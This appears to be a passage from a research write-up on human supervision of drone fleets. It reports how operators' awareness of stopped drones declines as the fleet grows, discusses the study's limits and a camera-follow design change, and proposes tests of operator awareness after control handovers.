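Most of the decline in operators' awareness of stopped drones occurred when the number of drones increased from 5 to 10. Over the same range, the total number of points covered almost doubled, from about 198 to 382. A manager who looked only at the finished work would see a success, even though the operator had become much less certain which drones needed help. With 15 drones, several pilots switched to mostly leaving the automation alone and stepping in only when it reported a problem.

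The results come from six people, whose scores varied widely. *FleetScape* compares fleet sizes but not displays, so it can't show that this display makes control status clearer than an ordinary screen. It also combines manual control with the other reasons for a stop, so a pilot could score well without remembering which drone was under manual control.

One design change is relevant to handovers. When a pilot selected a drone, an early version immediately zoomed in on it and followed it. This let pilots take control faster, but they said they lost track of the rest of the fleet. The final version moves the view more gently and marks the selected drone.

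A good way to test the guard would be to pause the simulation a few seconds after a handover, hide the screens and ask the operator who is steering each drone. In other runs, the researchers could send a new plan just after a takeover and measure whether the operator notices that the vehicle has rejected it. They would need to count every operator who never responds. Some of these runs should use real vehicles, because in the 2019 robot experiments the struggle over control became clear only when operators searched a real building.
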